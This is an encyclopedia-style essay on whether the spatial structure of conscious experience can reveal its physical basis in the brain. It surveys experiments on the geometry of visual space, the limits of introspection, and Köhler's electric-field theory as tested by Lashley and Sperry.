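# Whether the spatial form of conscious experience is evidence about the physical mechanism that produces it

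## The inference from experienced space to its physical basis

Conscious experience, at least in people, has a spatial form. Objects appear at distances and in directions, surfaces seem to extend, and sounds and aches seem to come from somewhere. Brain activity is also arranged in space, but its arrangement does not look like the scene a person experiences. Some philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have thought that one can work out from the way space appears what kind of physical thing produces the appearance. Over the past century their candidates have included electric fields in the cortex, a three-dimensional model inside the brain, a grid of connected neurons, and a wave in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. This question is narrower than why there is any experience at all. *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists the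 spatial structure of visual experience among the things neuroscience can try to explain while leaving that harder question open.

Take an ordinary scene. Someone sits at a desk whose front edge looks straight, and a door closes somewhere behind the chair. Worden (2026), in *The projective wave theory of consciousness*, treats both kinds of fact as data. The edge looks straight, a taut thread confirms that it is straight, and so the geometry of the experience matches the geometry of the room. The sound, too, has a place in the experience. From facts like these the inference runs in three steps:

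1. Experience has some spatial feature F. The desk's edge, for instance, appears straight.
2. According to a linking principle, F requires a substrate of a certain kind, or at least makes that kind much likelier than others.
3. So the substrate is probably of that kind.

Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, argues that an observer can find the dimensions of conscious experience by attending to it, and can infer from them the dimensions of the information that the brain encodes.

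"Experienced space" here means the spatial layout that things have in someone's experience, which can differ from their physical layout, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Experienced space can also be empty of objects. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) ask the reader to imagine staring at a large, dark, empty screen. The screen still looks extended, with countless possible spots on it that overlap and include one another. Visual experience contains no spots behind the head, but we can hear a door close there. Experienced space therefore reaches further in hearing than in sight, and a theory of the visual part alone is incomplete.

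The "substrate" of an experience is the physical thing or process that produces it or is identical with it. The definition allows both possibilities because the usual experiments do not settle which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an injury that abolishes an experience by destroying some neural state is consistent with either. "Substrate" is narrower than "correlate". A sufficient supply of oxygen is also a correlate of experience, but it would not explain why a desk looks straight.

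### Linking principles

A linking principle is an assumption that connects a feature of experience with a feature of the substrate. The inference needs one because even a complete description of neurons would not include how a desk looks. In the 1980s, the vision scientist Davida Teller gave such principles a general form: if certain neurons, Y, are in certain states, Z, then a person has the perception X. *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"* (Movshon, 2013) takes this form as its starting point. The cases differ mostly in which states they substitute for Z and in how much they require of those states.

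Almost every neuroscientist accepts that different experiences require different brain states. The physiologist Giles Brindley put this principle in a usable form by proposing that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, a person cannot tell the resulting sensations apart. For example, two lights that have identical effects on the three classes of colour-sensitive cell in the eye must look the same. But two lights that look the same may have affected those cells differently, because the brain may lose the difference later on. If someone can tell two stimuli apart, a scientist can safely infer that something in the brain differs between them.

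That does not help much with the desk. If the person can tell a straight edge from a slightly bowed one, the two edges have different effects on the brain, but the principle does not establish whether either effect is straight or bowed, or has any shape at all. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, make the same distinction, arguing that judgements of whether two stimuli differ rest on a clear linking hypothesis, while judgements of how a stimulus appears do not. "The edge looks straight" is a judgement of appearance, as are most of the observations from which theorists have inferred a mechanism.

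Researchers have proposed stronger principles to fill the gap. In 1896 the psychologist Georg Elias Müller stated, among other axioms, that equalities, similarities and differences in perception correspond to equalities, similarities and differences in the nervous system. *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) traces back to Müller a looser family of principles that Teller found vision scientists using, according to which a physiological process that "looks like" a perceptual one explains it. Teller meant this as a guide to where to look for causes, and Pessoa and colleagues think even "explains" is too strong. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness proposes the strongest link, that an experience is identical with a cause-effect structure. This structure is the full set of causes and effects that the parts of a system specify within the system,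 together with their overlaps.

*The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024), an earlier version of Worden's work, divides such principles into two parts. When physicists explain heat by molecular motion, a selection law identifies the relevant property as the kinetic energy of molecules rather than, for instance, their gravitational energy. A decoding law adds that the quantity of heat is proportional to that kinetic energy. Worden observes that the bare statement "heat is molecular motion" would have given experimenters almost nothing to test, and that the quantitative part made their work possible. A theory of consciousness also needs a selection law to specify which brain events give rise to experience, and a decoding law to specify how the properties of those events determine the properties of the experience. Arguments from spatial form depend on the decoding law, because a theory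 that only identifies the right neurons doesn't predict whether the desk's edge will look straight.

### Content, vehicle and correspondence

A farmer can describe a field with a map or by reading the coordinates of its corners over the telephone. The content of a representation is what it represents, here the shape of the field. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, such as the ink on the map or the sounds on the telephone. Lehar reports a similar example from the psychologist Max Velmans, in which a videotape stores a moving picture as magnetic patterns that do not resemble it.

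A first-order correspondence holds between an experience and its physical substrate when the substrate itself has the property experienced, for example by being extended in three dimensions. A flat map corresponds to a flat field in this way. In a second-order correspondence, relations among the substrate's states match relations among experiences, though the states need not share the experienced properties. A list of coordinates for the field's corners is not flat, but corners that are closer together have coordinates that differ less, and a surveyor could recover every distance from the list. The psychologist Roger Shepard drew the distinction in 1968 for shapes and the mind's representations of them. *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* explains his idea that similarities between shapes correspond to similarities between their representations, while a shape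 need not correspond to its own representation. More recently, *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* applies this idea to experience, proposing that a shade of red is the experience it is because of its graded differences from other colours, and that those differences map onto a structure among neural states.

The choice between the two correspondences greatly affects what F can show. If straight-looking edges require something straight in the substrate, anatomy already rules out many candidates. If they require only a set of states with the right relations to one another, then neurons, fields, waves and lists of numbers could all qualify. Lehar and the philosopher Daniel Dennett take opposite sides in the long dispute over whether vehicles must resemble their contents, and much of that dispute is about which of these requirements to accept.

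Asking what shape the substrate has also raises a practical difficulty. Teller and Edward Pugh used the name "bridge locus" for the set of neurons whose activity forms the immediate substrate of visual perception, which suggests a single place. Movshon doubts that these neurons are all in one place. Anatomists have found at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas of the cortex, and the network has no unique order from first stage to last. If the relevant neurons are scattered across many areas, it is hard to say what it would mean for the substrate to be straight, or three-dimensional in any interesting sense. A second-order correspondence could still hold, because relations among states do not depend on where the cells are.

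### V1 and its map

Several arguments about experienced space depend on facts about the primary visual cortex, or V1. It lies in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, and is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron in V1 has a receptive field, the part of external space in which a suitable stimulus can make it fire. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and this arrangement is called a retinotopic map. The map keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve relative distances, because the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than an equal area near the margin of sight. The map is also split between the two hemispheres. If the person at the desk looks at the middle of the edge, the left part of the edge excites cells in the right hemisphere and the right part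 excites cells in the left.

V1 therefore has only a rough first-order correspondence with visual space. It is a surface whose layout follows that of the scene, but the edge looks straight and unbroken, while the cells that respond to it form two separate bands that need not be straight. Worden raises this objection against neural theories in general, asking why experience should be undistorted if it arises from a distorted cortex. A defender of second-order correspondence can answer that the distortion does not matter as long as the relations are right. Neither side can use V1 to explain the experience of the closing door, because no V1 cell has a receptive field behind the head.

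### How much the form of experience can prove

Nobody in this debate needs F to prove a mechanism outright. It would be enough if F made the mechanism more probable, and there is a standard rule for that. Let M be the proposed mechanism and R its rival. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of M divided by the probability of R before considering F, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after considering F. The likelihood ratio is the probability of F given M divided by the probability of F given R.

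Suppose no one has yet detected M, and we give it a prior probability of 0.01. R covers all the alternatives, so its prior probability is 0.99 and the prior odds are 1 to 99. If F is just as likely on R as on M, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of M stays at 0.01, however well M fits the experience. If F is three times as likely on M as on R, the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability of M rises to about 0.03. For M to become as probable as R, F would have to be 99 times as likely on M as on R.

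Doubt about the linking principle weakens the evidence by bringing the likelihoods closer together. Suppose F has a probability of 0.9 on M. On R, it has a probability of 0.3 if the principle is true, but 0.9 if the principle is false, because R would then be as likely as M to produce F. Someone who gives the principle a probability of 0.5, regardless of which mechanism is right, should give F a probability of 0.6 on R. The likelihood ratio then drops from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of M ends up at about 0.015.

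Worden credits the wave theory with about 1,000 bits of support from the rich detail of experienced space, but details favour M only to the extent that R makes them less probable. The straight look of the desk's edge may not favour M, because the edge is in fact straight and a brain that guides hands around furniture needs to register that. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does*, Haun and Tononi (2019) consider a rival of roughly this kind while defending their own account. On this rival view, areas of cortex with maps need only represent the environment, and experience inherits its spatial structure from what they represent. The view has its own linking principle, which ties experience to the content of a representation but not to its physical vehicle. Anyone who accepts that principle will expect the edge to look straight on almost any mechanism that represents the room accurately.

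Five questions follow for any attempt to argue from experienced space to a mechanism:

- Which feature of experience does the argument use?
- Which linking principle connects that feature with the substrate?
- Which mechanism follows?
- Do rival mechanisms predict the same feature?
- What test has anyone made, apart from noting the feature itself?

In the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion, two rectangles sit side by side with the same luminance everywhere except near their shared border, where luminance rises to a peak on the left side and dips to a trough on the right. People see a uniformly brighter rectangle on the left and a uniformly darker one on the right. Pessoa and colleagues describe how a theorist might infer a neural mechanism from this uniform step in brightness. The theorist assumes that the spatial pattern of neural activity at the bridge locus must match the spatial pattern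 of perceived brightness, point for point. Since the retina receives no such step, the theorist concludes that the brain must create one through "filling-in", in which activity spreads from the border across each rectangle until the neural pattern has the shape of the percept.

On Dennett's rival account, the brain could register that the left region is brighter without painting it in, much as a caption can record that a wall is white without any white paint. The illusion would look the same either way, so its appearance supports filling-in only if we already assume the point-for-point match. Pessoa and colleagues call the requirement of such a match "analytic isomorphism" and reject it, because they see no reason why an explanation of vision must end in a stage that mirrors the percept. They nevertheless conclude from physiological recordings and measurable effects on perception that filling-in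 does occur in brightness perception, and that Dennett is wrong about this case. Such evidence can distinguish the two mechanisms because only filling-in requires activity to spread through the middle of the rectangle.

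## How well the form of experienced space is known

Arguments that infer a brain mechanism from how a desk looks assume that we know how it looks. Few people would dispute that the front edge looks straight. It is harder to say whether the top looks rectangular or seems to narrow towards the back, and whether its corners look like right angles. Psychologists have asked observers such questions for more than a century, and no single geometry fits the answers.

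### Blumenfeld's alleys

In 1913 the psychologist Walter Blumenfeld published a study of how people line up small lights. Erkelens (2015), in *The Perspective Structure of Visual Space*, reconstructs the results from Blumenfeld's tables. Two rows of small flames extended away from the observer in a dark room, at about eye level. The farthest pair stayed fixed, and the others could move only sideways. In one task, the observer adjusted the flames until the rows looked straight, parallel and symmetrical. In the other, the observer adjusted each pair until its flames looked as far apart as those in the farthest pair, if possible without looking along the rows.

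In Euclid's geometry, making two rows of flames parallel and keeping them the same distance apart have the same solution, because parallel lines are equally far apart everywhere. But all four people who completed both of Blumenfeld's tasks set the flames wider apart when matching distances than when making the rows parallel. The rows set as parallel were almost straight but drew together towards the observer, and people who had just set them reported that the nearer pairs were closer together than the farthest pair. Graphs of these "alleys" usually stretch the sideways scale fourfold, which makes the difference look larger than it was.

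The mathematician Rudolf Luneburg concluded in the 1940s that visual space is hyperbolic. The meaning of the term is easiest to see from a rule of Gauss's about triangles. On a surface of constant curvature K, a triangle with area A and angles α, β and γ, measured in radians, satisfies

α + β + γ − π = KA.

On a flat plane, the curvature K is zero and the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a sphere, K is positive and they add up to more, which geometers call the elliptic case. On a hyperbolic surface, which curves like a saddle, K is negative and they add up to less. Two straight lines that leave the observer side by side on a hyperbolic surface spread apart as they recede. Traced back from the fixed far pair of flames, they lie inside any pair of rows with a constant separation, which is the order Blumenfeld found. The argument assumes that rows that look parallel are the straight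 lines of the curved space, and Erkelens objects that nobody has shown this.

Erkelens fits the same settings with a space that is not curved at all. Railway tracks seem to converge, and in this model they do so because lines running away from the observer meet at a finite distance v. Wagner, Hatfield and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiating between Affine and Perspective-Based Models for the Geometry of Visual Space*, write the transformation as

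x′ = xv / (y + v) and y′ = yv / (y + v),

where x is a point's distance to the side, y its distance ahead, and x′ and y′ the corresponding apparent distances. However large y becomes, y′ never exceeds v. This is a projective transform, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight and can bring infinitely distant points to a finite distance. With v at 0.74 metres, Erkelens reproduced the parallel alleys with an average error of 5.4 millimetres. The equidistant alleys needed a further rule, relating apparent size to apparent distance, and then came out with an average error of 4.6 millimetres.

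With v at 0.74 metres, the model predicts that a flame four metres away will appear to be only 62 centimetres away. Erkelens accepts that the model predicts ratios of apparent distances but not the distances themselves. Still, a flat space fits the alleys closely enough that they cannot establish that visual space is curved.

A theorist who wants to infer a mechanism needs to know which of these descriptions is right. *Investigation of the neural origin of non-Euclidean visual space* (2025) aims to supply the neural explanation that Luneburg's model lacked. It derives a hyperbolic geometry from the Fisher information of a population of neurons, which measures how well their activity distinguishes between slightly different stimuli. If experienced space is flat, it has no hyperbolic geometry for this derivation to explain.

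### Triangles and pointers outdoors

In *Direct Measurement of the Curvature of Visual Space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and Lappin (2000) tested Gauss's rule outdoors in ordinary viewing conditions. An observer stayed at the centre of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 to 20 metres and adjusted a pointer at one corner until it seemed to aim at another. The settings gave the triangle's apparent angles, whose sum was sometimes above 180 degrees and sometimes below, by as much as 30 degrees. The curvature was elliptic near the observer, hyperbolic farther away, and close to zero at very large distances. Luneburg's space has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot match this pattern.

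A later experiment by some of the same researchers raised doubts about the whole idea of measuring a curvature. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2008), in *Exocentric pointing in depth*, had five observers on a lawn aim a pointer at a target, with both between 1 and 32 metres away. They then swapped the pointer and the target, so that the observer aimed back the other way. If one straight line in visual space joins the two places, both settings should follow it. On the lawn, that line might bow to one side, but it should not bend first one way and then the other. In 91 per cent of cases, the two settings fitted only an S-shaped curve. Observers aimed too near when pointing towards themselves and mostly too far out when pointing away.

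Koenderink and colleagues conclude that the notion of visual space needs to be discarded or amended, for instance by letting its structure depend on where the eyes are fixed. They also found no marked effect of distance, which conflicts with the result from 2000. They suspect that the older apparatus caused the discrepancy, because its targets were larger at greater distances while its pointer stayed the same size.

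The apparatus is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shift from elliptic to hyperbolic also appears in a task with no pointer. In *The visual perception of long outdoor distances*, Norman, Lewis and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier study in which observers moved the sides of a triangle on a grassy field until it looked equilateral. The settings were elliptic when the fixed side measured 2 metres and tended to be hyperbolic when it measured 15 metres. But the results also depended a lot on the task. Two observers whose large triangles were Euclidean then matched a depth to a width in the same field, and they treated about six metres of depth as equal to four metres of width.

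People also differ from one another. In the 2024 experiment, 16 observers had cones placed along a pavement to mark six intervals that looked equal. The nearest interval was 17 metres long. One typical observer made the last interval 2.6 times as long as the first, but about half the group were fairly accurate. People may differ even more with pictures. In *Varieties of pictorial vision*, Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans tested more than 90 untrained people and found individual errors that were huge compared with textbook effects.

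Wagner and Hatfield tested a close counterpart of the desk's corners. They taped five squares to a corridor floor, between half a metre and eight metres from the observer, and asked people to set a cardboard compass to the apparent angle of each corner. In the second of two experiments, with 30 participants, the near corners averaged 84.2 degrees and the far corners 88.2. A perspective model correctly predicts that the near corners will look smaller. But if the resulting space is flat, the four angles must add up to 360 degrees, so the far corners should look larger than right angles. The averages add up to about 345. Whether the compass started closed or fully open changed the settings by only about two degrees, so the starting position cannot account for the shortfall.

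Researchers disagree about how to interpret these findings. Wagner and colleagues keep the concept of visual space but hold that any statement about its geometry applies to particular instructions and viewing conditions. Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, reject a consistent visual space altogether. Their most telling evidence concerns Pappus's theorem, which specifies points that must fall on one line and requires no notion of length or angle. Koenderink's group had found that people's settings obeyed the theorem. Smeets and Brenner used the Poggendorff illusion, in which a slanting line seems misaligned with its continuation beyond a gap, and obtained settings that violated it.

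Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster (2012), in *A Demonstration of 'Broken' Visual Space*, reach a similar conclusion about depth. In their virtual environment, people's comparisons implied that object A was farther than B and B farther than D, but also that A was nearer than C and C nearer than D. No arrangement of objects in a real space can have those distances, because A would have to be both farther and nearer than D.

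*New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes researchers who defend a weaker kind of order. One group holds that observers recover a scene's shape except for a uniform stretch or shear, which leaves parallel lines parallel. Another holds that, for shaded surfaces, observers recover little more than which points are neighbours.

### Looking, judging and reaching

All these experiments record what people do with a pointer, a cone or a compass. The geometry of experience is how experienced places relate to one another. The accuracy of spatial judgement is how closely someone's estimate agrees with a physical measurement, and the accuracy of action is how closely a movement, such as a reach, meets its target. Any one of these can match the physical layout while another does not. For example, someone looking down a railway line can correctly judge that the rails are parallel even though they appear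 to converge.

Instructions partly determine which of these an experiment measures. Wagner and colleagues distinguish asking for an object's physical size from asking for the size it appears to have, and they asked for apparent size in their work with squares. Participants may still interpret that request differently. Wagner pooled 125 data sets on how the size of objects looks at different distances. In the studies that asked for apparent size, judgments were accurate on average, with as many overestimates as underestimates. Wagner suggests that some participants reported physical size, some size in perspective, and some the share of the visual field that the object filled.

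Even a sincere judgement of depth may differ from the depth experienced. *Visual Space and the Perception / Cognition Divide* cites a 2010 experiment in which people judged that a dot and a background texture loomed towards them by the same amount, but saw the dot moving distinctly in front of the texture. Someone who had only their numerical judgements would place the dot and the texture at the same depth.

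Action is an even less direct guide. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Smeets and Brenner point out that dots marking the ends of the lines still look evenly spaced, so people can reach accurately for an endpoint however long the line looks. With another size illusion, people lift the seemingly larger object with more force but open their fingers no wider to grasp it. Smeets and Brenner's explanation is that people use positions on the object to place their fingers, but the force they apply depends on the weight they expect, and therefore on apparent size.

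Skilled behaviour does not show that experienced space is equally precise, since a hand can find the edge of a desk without the edge looking exactly where it is. Worden (2024), in *Testing the Brain Wave Hypothesis*, argues that neurons store three-dimensional positions too imprecisely for the spatial tasks that animals, including insects, perform well. If so, animals need a more precise spatial memory, but experienced space need not be as precise as that memory.

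### Flat canvas or deep scene

Theorists also disagree about the number of dimensions. Worden describes experienced space as a precise model of an animal's surroundings, with depth as one of its dimensions, and matches it with a proposed wave that represents the three-dimensional space around the animal. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does* starts from the night sky, which Haun and Tononi describe as roughly a two-dimensional canvas. They acknowledge that this is incomplete because it leaves out depth.

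Haun and Tononi do not deny that a room looks deep, but their theory and Worden's start from different data, and each set of data suits the proposed mechanism. A main reason Haun and Tononi give for choosing space is that they can name a plausible substrate, grid-like areas of cortex. Worden stresses the round shape of the thalamus, which could hold waves running in all three directions. Choosing a feature because a mechanism can account for it is a reasonable way to begin a theory, but it makes the match between them weaker evidence for that mechanism, since a different feature might have favoured a rival mechanism.

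The disagreement is older than either theory. *Does Visual Space Exist and is it a Single Entity?* traces a spherical geometry of vision to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that the eye alone cannot perceive depth and that visual experience resembles a projection onto a sphere around the observer. Kant and the psychologist James Gibson favoured a Euclidean geometry. The philosopher Gary Hatfield, who co-wrote the study of squares, reports that railway tracks appear to converge while also receding into the distance. Tracks pictured on an upright plane would converge but not recede, so Hatfield concludes that visual space is contracted in depth but not flat.

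### What introspection can settle

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that looking more carefully will settle such questions. In *Do Things Look Flat?* (2006), he considers whether a penny seen at an angle looks elliptical. Philosophers from Malebranche and Hume to Michael Tye and Alva Noë have held that in some sense it does. Schwitzgebel finds no such appearance and admits that even this simple case baffles him.

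Schwitzgebel's explanation is that people describe vision by analogy with familiar media. Writers who compare seeing with painting or photography tend to find flattened shapes in their experience. Ancient Greek writers, who compared it with impressions in wax, were less inclined to find them, and so were psychologists around 1900, when the stereoscope was popular. If the penny's apparent shape were obvious to anyone who attended to it, such analogies should have little influence.

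In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Schwitzgebel extends the doubt to the clarity of vision. Many people believe they see a large part of a scene clearly at once. Daniel Dennett proposed a test in which a person takes a playing card without looking at it, holds it out to one side at arm's length, stares straight ahead, and slowly brings the card towards the centre of view. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card must come before they can identify it.

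Experiments confirm that people overestimate what they see away from the centre of gaze. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (2020), Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson used headsets that tracked people's gaze and removed colour from their peripheral vision. In the most extreme condition, less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour, and almost a third of observers did not notice. People also miss large changes to a scene, a failure known as change blindness. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed in 1997 that when two versions of a photograph alternate with a brief blank between them, observers often need many seconds to find a substantial difference. Participants reported no noticeable change when Svarverud and colleagues enlarged a virtual scene to four times its size between one view and the next.

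Missing a change does not prove that the detail was absent from experience, because noticing a change also requires remembering the earlier view. This objection applies less to the card test, since the card is in view throughout. The test suggests that people think their experience contains detail that they could get only by moving their eyes.

Defenders of arguments from experience can reply that these errors concern details, not the broad features of experienced space. Whether the penny looks round or elliptical, it takes up a region with other regions around it. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does* holds that this extendedness is more open to introspection than colour or pain, because a person can pick out parts of it and see how they overlap. Even a uniform dark sky looks extended, and it contains no object to misdescribe. *What is consciousness and what it is for* (2025) also treats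 extension as the fundamental property of conscious contents, but grants that we know best how they extend at the focus and less well elsewhere.

The reply is convincing about extendedness itself. Blumenfeld's observers could not have begun their task unless the flames appeared in different places, and Schwitzgebel's examples do not challenge that. The reply is less convincing about the finer structure of overlapping spots that Haun and Tononi describe. Someone who cannot name a playing card at the edge of vision is poorly placed to confirm that the same area contains countless distinct small spots.

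Relying on gross features also weakens the inference to a mechanism. A retinotopic map, an electric field and a wave could each be proposed as the basis of an experience that is merely extended, so extendedness alone is little evidence for one over the others. Precise features could distinguish them better, but only if experience is that precise. Suppose a theory predicts an object's apparent position within a certain margin, while its rival allows a much wider range. If observers can confirm the position only to within a margin eight times as large, the likelihood ratio shrinks by a factor of eight, a loss of three bits for every position counted as independent evidence. Anyone who claims that the detail of experienced space gives a theory hundreds of bits of support would lose much of that support, unless they can show that the experience itself is as precise as the theory predicts, and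 not just the observer's judgement or reaching movements.

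## Köhler's electric fields in the cortex

When we see, one thing can appear to lie between two others. From features of experience like this, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler inferred that electric currents spread through the visual cortex when we see, and that their pattern gives experience its form. Köhler had studied physics under Max Planck and was a founder of Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how perceived wholes can have properties that their parts lack. Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry used surgery to test his hypothesis in the 1950s.

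### Experienced order and functional order

Köhler gave the example of three white points on a black surface, one of them between the other two. We see that the middle point is between the others just as we see that it is white. Köhler reasoned that if its whiteness depends on something in the brain, so does its being between the others, and some feature of the brain's activity must correspond to that relation. He applied the same reasoning to all spatial order in experience. The National Academy of Sciences' *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002) quotes his 1947 statement that the order we experience in space always has the same structure as "a functional order in the distribution of underlying brain processes". Köhler called this principle isomorphism.

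The physiologist Ewald Hering and, later, Müller had already used a narrower version of this principle. If one sound is louder than a second and softer than a third, they held, the brain process for the first must also come between the other two in some respect, such as the frequency of nerve impulses. The three sounds need never occur together. Köhler extended the principle to spatial order within a single scene, where one point appears between two others and all three are present at once.

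The word "functional" distinguishes Köhler's principle from the idea of a picture in the head. On a railway, one station is between two others if every train between them has to pass through it, however much the track curves. Similarly, one brain process can be functionally between two others because their influence on each other passes through it, even if the three are not in a straight line. A distorted map in V1 is therefore not an immediate objection to Köhler. Henle (1984) points out in *A rejoinder to Pribram* that Köhler proposed a functional isomorphism between brain processes and experience, which does not involve the sense organs, so the image on the retina could have any shape.

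A picture in the head would also seem to need someone to look at it. In *An old Pseudoproblem*, Köhler addresses the related puzzle of why we see things outside ourselves although they depend on processes inside us. He answers that the body we experience depends on brain processes too. When a desk appears in front of that body, the relation between them corresponds to a relation between two sets of processes in the same brain. So nothing has to project the desk outwards, and no inner observer has to look at it.

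Köhler's principle therefore requires more than a second-order correspondence but less than a first-order one. A list of coordinates can preserve all the relations among three points, but its entries do not act on one another. Köhler wanted the relations in the brain to consist of actual influences among simultaneous processes, but he did not require those processes to be white, straight or flat.

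### Why Köhler chose currents

Köhler's argument for such influences began with an illusion of motion that Max Wertheimer, another founder of the school, had studied. If one light flashes and another flashes nearby a moment later, people may see a single light move from the first place to the second. In *Gestalt Psychology Today*, Köhler (1959) argues that the two flashes must interact somewhere. Since people are aware only of the movement, he concludes that the interaction must take place among the underlying processes rather than in what they see. He applied the same argument to the way separate dots form groups.

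Physics offered examples of systems whose parts depend on the whole. If a steady current flows through a conducting fluid, the electric potential V satisfies

∇ · (σ∇V) = 0

everywhere except at the sources of the current, where σ is the conductivity of the fluid. The equation states that as much current leaves any small region as enters it. Where σ is uniform, the potential at each point equals the average potential over any sphere centred on it that contains no source. Nobody can work out the potential at one point without taking the rest of the fluid into account, and a change of conductivity in one place alters the flow elsewhere. Köhler saw the same dependence in perception, where a line counts as a corner or a boundary only as part of a larger figure. Impulses travelling along separate nerve fibres seemed to him too isolated from one another to explain this. Brain tissue is full of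 salty fluid and conducts electricity, so he proposed that currents flow through it from cell to cell.

The last step is the weakest, because Köhler's examples support the idea that something in the brain settles into a stable state as a whole, but things other than a conducting fluid can do this. The National Academy of Sciences notes that self-organising systems and parallel networks, which became common in cognitive science in the 1980s, are also physical Gestalten in Köhler's sense. A network of neurons that excite and inhibit one another can settle into a pattern in which each cell's state depends on the others. If such a network is as likely as a current to produce the experience of one point between two others, the experience has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither, so Köhler needed other evidence for currents.

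### Figural after-effects

In 1944 Köhler and his colleague Hans Wallach published a long series of experiments on figural after-effects, the distortions people see after looking at a figure for a while. In a typical demonstration, the observer stares at a mark for about a minute with an outline figure to one side of it. The experimenter then replaces the figure with test shapes. A test shape near where the outline was seems to have shifted away from it, and its apparent size may change.

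Köhler had expected something like them. On his theory, a contour causes a current to flow through the surrounding tissue. A current can change the medium that carries it, so prolonged inspection should lower the conductivity of the tissue where the current was strongest, making σ in the equation non-uniform. The current from the test shape then flows around this more resistant tissue, and because experienced position follows the distribution of current, the shape appears displaced. This is a better argument than the one from the three points, because the theory predicted a new effect rather than just accommodating a familiar one.

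Two problems weaken the after-effects as evidence for Köhler's theory. First, his group found similar after-effects in the third dimension of visual space and in other senses, including the sense of the position and movement of the limbs. The theory could extend to these cases, but it did not readily explain how currents in a folded sheet of cortex would represent depth. Second, fatigue in neurons could also produce the after-effects. In 1952 the psychologists Charles Osgood and Albert Heyer proposed that prolonged inspection of a contour tires the neurons that respond to it. When a new contour appears nearby, the tired cells on one side of it respond less than the fresh cells on the other, so the peak of activity shifts away from the old contour. This explanation predicts displacement in the same direction as Köhler's theory does, but needs no current from cell to cell. The National Academy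 of Sciences calls the after-effects a real discovery but doubts that Köhler's hypothesis explains them best.

Köhler next looked for the currents themselves. In 1949 he and Richard Held placed electrodes on the scalps of awake people, over the occipital lobe, and recorded steady voltages while an object moved back and forth in view. With eye movements controlled, the direction of the current changed in step with the object's movement. Köhler later reported similar currents in the human auditory cortex and in direct recordings from the cortex of cats.

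These recordings established that slow electrical changes accompany perception in the relevant part of the brain. However, when an object moves across the retina, activity moves across the retinotopic map in V1, and the electrical effects of that activity move with it. The scalp voltage should therefore follow the object whether the currents shape experience or are only a by-product of the cells' activity. Distinguishing these possibilities required altering the currents while leaving most of the neurons intact.

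### Gold, tantalum and mica

Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes reported the first such attempt in 1951. They trained monkeys to choose between visual patterns, then laid strips of gold foil on the surface of the visual cortex or pushed gold pins into it, and tested the monkeys again. Gold conducts electricity far better than brain tissue, so it should have diverted current that would otherwise have spread through the cortex, distorting the current's distribution. If that distribution determines the shapes an animal sees, the familiar patterns should have looked different and the monkeys should have made mistakes, but they continued to choose correctly.

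Sperry's group made the test more severe. In two papers of 1955, Sperry, Nancy Miner and Ronald Myers worked with cats trained to distinguish between very similar shapes. The experiments altered the visual cortex in three ways:

- Knife cuts beneath the surface divided the grey matter into many small compartments. The cuts severed nerve fibres that run sideways within the cortex, and scar tissue in them would have altered the path of a current.
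- Pieces of tantalum wire, a metal that tissue tolerates well, provided short circuits inside the cortex, as Lashley's pins had done.
- Plates of mica, an electrical insulator, stood in the cortex as barriers, so that current had to flow around them.

The wires attract current and the plates block it, but either should have distorted the shapes the cats saw. According to the National Academies' *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, none of the three procedures impaired the function of the cortex.

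Sperry had obtained a similar result with movement ten years earlier. He cut vertical partitions into the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm, first on one side of the brain and about three weeks later on the other, and found surprisingly little disturbance of coordination. Microscopic examination confirmed that the cuts had divided the grey matter as intended. Sperry concluded that parts of the cortex influence one another almost entirely through fibres that run down into the white matter and come up again elsewhere. If so, currents spreading sideways through the grey matter play little part in how the cortex works.

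### Köhler's reply

Köhler kept his theory, replying that the implants would have disturbed the currents much less than Lashley and Sperry supposed. Polarisation gives his reply some support. When a steady current flows between salty fluid and metal, charge builds up at the metal's surface and opposes further flow. A polarised pin therefore carries little current and is a poor short circuit.

Small objects also have only local effects. If a long wire of radius a lies across a uniform current, the electric field at a distance r from the wire's centre differs from its original strength by at most a fraction a²/r², whether the wire conducts perfectly or not at all. The change is at most 4 per cent at five radii from the centre and 1 per cent at ten. A few thin wires would therefore leave most of the pattern as it was.

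The defence works less well for the mica. A plate cannot lose its effect through polarisation, because it was never meant to conduct. It is also a much larger obstacle if it faces the current. For a long insulating plate of width 2w, the field directly behind its middle, at a distance x, is

E = E₀x / √(x² + w²).

The plate weakens the field behind it by 29 per cent at a distance of half the plate's width and by 11 per cent at a full width, and the current crowds together around the edges. These figures are only a guide, because real cortex is not uniform and Köhler's currents would not all have met the plates at right angles. Even so, several plates should have distorted the pattern over a large part of the area between them.

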